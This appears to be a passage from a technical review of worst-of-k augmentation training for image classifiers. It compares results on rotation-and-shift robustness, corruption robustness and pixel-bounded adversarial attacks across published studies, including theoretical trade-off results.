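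A network's design can protect it very well against shifts alone. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a transformer designed so that shifting the image, even by a fraction of a pixel, hardly changes its output. The test took the worst of 169 cyclic shifts, either up to 6 pixels in whole-pixel steps or up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps. The smaller version lost 2% of its accuracy and the larger one less than 1%, while comparable ordinary networks lost 25% and 14%. However, these shifts wrap around the image, and the design does not help with rotation.

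### What remains unprotected

The best grid results from Engstrom and colleagues and Yang and colleagues still leave a gap on every dataset, and the gap is wider on the harder datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Natural | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Worst-of-10, wider range, voting | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| House numbers | Worst-of-10, penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10, wider range, voting | 93.4% | 81.5% |
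| CIFAR-100 | Gradient search, penalty | 68.4% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10, voting | 74.9% | 56.5% |

On ImageNet, roughly one in four images that the model classifies correctly when unchanged is still misclassified under some small rotation and shift. Testing with single random transformations would hardly reveal this, because the same model's random accuracy without voting is 73.2%, 3 points below its natural accuracy.

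Training on the worst of k draws holds up less well when the family of transformations is larger. Barbany Mayor added shear and separate stretching of height and width, for six parameters in all. His model trained on the worst of ten draws scored 75.9% when tested on the worst of ten and 39.6% on the worst of a hundred, so nearly half of the digits that passed the first test would fail the second. The stretching went up to 40%, which may have made some of these digits hard to read, but the model had trained on the same family of transformations. A grid with five values per parameter would need 15,625 points, so for families of this size a tester has to use many more draws or a guided search.

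## Does that training protect against other kinds of change?

Training on the worst of k rotations and shifts does not protect against pixel-bounded perturbations. When an adversary may change the pixels slightly, these networks still misclassify nearly every image, as ordinary networks do. The training leaves accuracy on unchanged images about the same or raises it a little. The evidence on corruptions such as blur and snow is indirect, because most experiments chose hard examples in some other way. Those methods improved results by a point or two in some cases and made them much worse in others.

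### Unchanged images

Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, use the worst-of-k training loop for a different purpose, to raise natural accuracy. Their theorem covers altered copies of an image made by adding independent normal noise z, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. As in the earlier calculation for pixel noise, a small z changes the loss by a normal amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, where g is the gradient. The largest of k such numbers is positive on average, but their mean is zero on average. So

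$$\mathbb{E}\max_{j\le k}\ell(x+z_j)=\ell(x)+c_k\,\sigma\|g\|+O(\sigma^2), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\frac1k\sum_{j\le k}\ell(x+z_j)=\ell(x)+O(\sigma^2)$$

Training on the worst copy therefore adds a penalty on the length of the gradient that training on all k copies equally does not. This penalty favours a loss that changes slowly around each image. The constant c_k grows like √(log k). It is 1.03 for 4 copies, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20, so doubling k from 10 to 20 strengthens the penalty by only about a fifth.

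On ImageNet, Gong and colleagues used four copies of each training image and the CutMix augmentation, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.9% for ResNet-50 and by 0.2 to 0.5 points for six other networks. A 0.3-point gain on one network could be chance, but all seven improved. To save computation, they applied MaxUp only in a few final passes through the data, so a full run might gain more. The extra passes might also explain part of the gain. The theorem doesn't directly explain the gain, because pasting in a patch is a large change, not small random noise.

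*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest gain in natural accuracy for rotations and shifts. Training a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten draws, with a consistency penalty, gave 95.5% accuracy on unchanged images, compared with 93.7% after standard training. Each figure comes from a single run, and the baseline may be weak, since Tramèr and Boneh got 95.7% from standard training of a wide network. In the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues described earlier, natural accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on ImageNet. These results support at most a small effect in either direction.

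### Corruptions that were absent from training

*AugMix*, an earlier augmentation method, sends each image through three random chains of simple operations, such as rotations and colour adjustments. It then blends the three results with each other and with the original, using random weights. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) keep the random operations but use up to ten gradient steps to choose the blending weights that raise the loss most. They test on 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and weather effects, and exclude any overlapping operations from training.

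On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the largest network tested scored 71.7% with standard training, 89.1% with AugMix and 92.1% with AugMax. On ImageNet, a smaller network scored 30.9%, 34.6% and 35.0% with the same three methods. Most of the improvement therefore came from AugMix's random variety, and AugMax's choice of hard blends added 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points on ImageNet.

Even that overstates the effect of the choice, because AugMax also added a new normalisation layer, which rescales the signals inside the network. On another CIFAR-10 network, AugMax and the layer together gained 1.7 points over AugMix. Adding the same layer to AugMix gained 0.7 points, so the harder blends account for about 0.9.

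It matters a great deal which settings the search controls. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tried attacking the strengths of the operations, such as the angle of a rotation, which is closer to what worst-of-k training does. They ran this comparison on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Strengths of operations | Blending weights | Natural accuracy | Average over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | none | 78.0% | 48.5% |
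| AugMix | random | random | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| AugMax | random | worst | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| AdvMix | worst | random | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| AdvMax | worst | worst | 56.6% | 38.7% |

Training with the worst strengths scored 6 points lower on corruptions than training with random strengths, and choosing the worst of every setting did worse than standard training. The researchers argue that training needs variety as well as difficulty, and that a search that controls every setting keeps producing similar images. Worst-of-ten selection would probably do less harm, because it picks from only ten random draws and so keeps some of the variety.

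In a worst-of-10 test with rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 30.3% with standard training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax. AugMix and AugMax both include rotations and shifts among their operations, so these gains don't show transfer to a new kind of change.

In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) include the corruption itself in training. They first train a generator, a network that turns a clear image into a snowy or hazy one. It learns from two collections of images, one for each kind of weather, which don't need to show the same scenes. Along with the image, the generator takes eight numbers that control the result. Each random choice of these numbers gives one draw, and the classifier trains on the worst of k draws.

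For traffic signs, the generator learned from mild corruption, level 2 on a scale of 5. A classifier trained on the worst of ten draws then scored 70.7% on snow, 70.1% on haze, 74.8% on rain and 89.4% on faded colours, all at level 5. These scores are 8 to 23 points higher than those of a standard classifier trained with labelled level-2 images. Worst-of-k training on mild corruption thus helped against severe forms of the same corruption, but this is a much smaller change than from rotation to snow.

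Robey and colleagues also compared worst-of-k with training on all k random draws. In the 16 comparisons they report across several datasets, worst-of-k was more accurate in eight, training on all the draws was more accurate in seven, and one was a tie. Average accuracy was 74.4% for worst-of-k, 74.1% for training on all the draws, and 71.3% for a gradient search over the eight numbers. Selecting the worst draw therefore barely improved accuracy over using all of them, but it needs only one backward pass on the generated images instead of k.

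The comparison may be unfair to worst-of-k. In the published pseudocode, the method draws settings for a whole batch of images k times and keeps the round with the highest total loss. Easy and hard draws mostly cancel out within a batch, so with 64 images, this raises the average loss only about an eighth as much as choosing the worst draw for each image would.

The same paper reports higher accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, such as a rise from 26.9% to 53.0% under changed brightness. These gains came from training on all three random draws, so they are evidence for random augmentation. All of these tests measure average accuracy under a corruption rather than accuracy on the worst version of each image.

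### From rotations to pixel noise, and back

Rowe and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network described above against pixel-bounded perturbations. It classified 82.3% of images correctly on a 300-point grid of rotations and shifts, and none under the pixel attack. On MNIST, the figures were 96.6% and 0.2%. Tramèr and Boneh's networks with rotation-and-shift training also had zero accuracy against pixel attacks.

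The expansion behind the MaxUp theorem suggests a reason. Small rotations and shifts can move a CIFAR-10 image in only three directions in its 3,072-dimensional pixel space. Training on the worst of several such changes penalises the gradient only along those three directions, so a pixel adversary can exploit the rest. Worst-of-k training on pixel noise penalises the whole gradient, and Gong and colleagues report that it produced classifiers with better certificates against pixel changes than gradient-based adversarial training did.

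Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* that rotating or shifting the pixel attacks during training made no difference to robustness either. Training on attacks designed to keep working after such transformations improved it by 1 to 4 points.

In the other direction, training on pixel-bounded perturbations does little for rotations and shifts. Three groups measured grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after such training:

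| Experiment | Standard | Pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 5.9% | about 9% |
| Rowe and colleagues | 25.9% | 18.5% |

The networks and grids differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Two rows show a gain of about 3 points, and one shows a loss of 7. In every row, the network still misclassifies more than four fifths of the images under at least one transformation in the grid after pixel training.

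On MNIST, pixel training lowered the grid accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' network from 26.0% to 1.2%. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 34.1% on the shifts-only grid but hardly changed on the rotations-only grid. In the other two studies, the standard MNIST networks already had close to zero accuracy on the grid, so pixel training could hardly lower it further. Engstrom and colleagues' standard network averages its signals over all positions before producing an output, which may be why it had some resistance before pixel training.

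*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) suggests that features that resist pixel perturbations do not necessarily resist rotation. Its experiments used training images altered to keep only features that resist pixel perturbations. Classifiers trained on these images handled rotations and shifts worse than classifiers trained on ordinary images, even when they were designed to handle such transformations.

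### Both changes at once

An adversary can also rotate an image and then alter its pixels. Engstrom and colleagues found that the accuracy losses from the two changes roughly add up. If a model is 85% accurate on unchanged images, loses 30 points to pixel changes and loses 10 to rotations, its accuracy under both would be about 45%.

Rowe and colleagues showed that the rule depends on the training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on several mixtures of the two changes, always with the consistency penalty. For the combined attack, they searched for the worst rotation and shift, then ran a gradient attack on the pixels of the transformed image. The fifth column below is calculated from the first three accuracy columns.

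| Trained on | Natural | Pixel attack | Rotation and shift grid | Both, if the losses added up | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack only | 84.9% | 56.6% | 18.5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| The worse of a pixel attack and worst-of-10 | 84.7% | 54.8% | 77.4% | 47.4% | 20.4% |
| A pixel attack on top of worst-of-10 | 82.8% | 44.5% | 68.0% | 29.7% | 23.7% |
| Random choice of pixel attack, worst-of-10 or both | 83.7% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 46.4% | 40.2% |

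The network in the second row does well against each change separately, but its accuracy drops 27 points more under the combination than the sum of the two separate drops. Its training included no images with both changes. The network in the last row trained on all three cases, and its drop under the combination was much closer to the sum. It also did better than the network trained only on the combination, which is surprising, but the comparison is based on one run of each. A stronger pixel attack lowered the last-row network's accuracy under both changes to 35.3%.

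Tramèr and Boneh tested networks against an adversary that could combine rotation and shift with pixel changes, within a shared limit. If it used 40% of the allowed rotation and shift, it could use only 60% of the allowed pixel change. The networks had been trained on whichever of the two kinds of change was worse for each image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.7% when the adversary had to choose one kind and 56.0% when it could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Testing each kind of change separately can therefore make a model look safer than it is, even when the mixture is no larger overall.

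### Does more of one mean less of the other?

Some researchers go further and argue that the two kinds of robustness conflict. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial two-class task. Each input is a grid of numbers. One number is a strong clue to the class. The others are weak clues, each only slightly correlated with the class, but they are reliable when added together.

A pixel adversary can change every number slightly, which is enough to reverse all the weak clues, so a model has to rely on the strong clue to resist it. An adversary who rotates and shifts the input can move the strong clue to any of N positions and hide it among the weak ones. A model can resist that by ignoring those positions and adding up the weak clues elsewhere, but the pixel adversary can reverse those. Tramèr and Boneh proved that a model's average error rate against the two adversaries is at least 1/2 minus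 a term that shrinks like 1/√N, so for large N a model that has to choose between two classes can do little better than guess.

Real networks do far better than that. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 network gets 65.7% of images right under whichever change is worse, while the best separate networks get 71.0% against pixel changes and about 83% against rotations and shifts. One network could reach 71.0% if there were no conflict, so joint training lowers accuracy by about 5 points. On MNIST the drop is about 8 points. In the artificial task, the only strong clue is in one movable pixel, whereas the shape of a digit or a dog covers many pixels and is still there after a small rotation. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is much simpler than real data.

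Rowe and colleagues proved that, on a similar task, no linear classifier can be right more than half the time under the combined attack, although one can exceed 99% accuracy on unchanged inputs. They note that this limit may not apply to deep networks.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, consider random transformations instead of the worst ones. In their artificial task, the strong clue is right with probability p and stays in place, like the centre pixel of a rotating image, while the weak clues move. If a model has accuracy A_pixel under pixel changes, its accuracy under random transformations satisfies

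$$A_{\text{spatial}}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-A_{\text{pixel}}\big)$$

If a model is equally accurate on both tests, the theorem limits that accuracy to at most p. A model that uses only the strong clue reaches this maximum, because neither change affects that clue. With p = 0.95, such a model is 95% accurate on both tests. The theorem therefore implies a serious conflict only if the strong clue is often wrong.

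Kamath and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of a conflict between robustness to rotations and robustness to pixel attacks. On four image datasets, they trained networks on random rotations over wider and wider ranges, up to 180 degrees either way. As the range widened, the networks' answers became more stable under rotation and less stable under pixel attacks. Training on larger and larger pixel changes had the opposite effect. Networks trained for one kind of robustness and then the other lost much of the first. A schedule that applied pixel attacks to randomly transformed images, and gradually made both harder, gave a better balance. The experiments used random augmentation, so they did not measure whether worst-of-k selection makes the conflict stronger.

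A network's design can create the same conflict. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) start with a linear classifier that ignores cyclic shifts. It has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the image's average brightness. If two classes have nearly the same average brightness, a tiny change to every pixel is enough to change the classifier's decision. They prove that some very wide networks behave like this linear classifier in simple cases.

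Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report the opposite for networks whose filters respond predictably to rotation and changes of size. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these networks resisted two standard gradient attacks better than ordinary convolutional networks, without any training on attacks. Their theoretical explanation is weak. One theorem shows that the gradient has the same length at an image and at its rotated copies, but that length could still be large. The abstract also mentions only gradient attacks, which can miss failures, so stronger attacks might shrink the advantage. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every gain in rotation robustness must reduce pixel robustness.

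### Experiments still missing

None of these studies took a network trained on the worst of ten rotations and shifts, with no other new augmentation, and tested it on blur, noise or snow. The natural comparison would be a network trained on single random rotations and shifts. The test would take little compute, because the usual corruption benchmarks have 15 corruptions at five levels each. That makes 75 versions of every image, about a tenth as many as the 775-point grid requires.

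The pixel attacks in these experiments were also too strong to show whether worst-of-k training makes networks more fragile to pixel changes. Standard networks already score about zero against these attacks, so a more fragile network would get the same score. Smaller pixel changes that leave a standard network with perhaps half its accuracy could reveal a difference between random augmentation and worst-of-k training.
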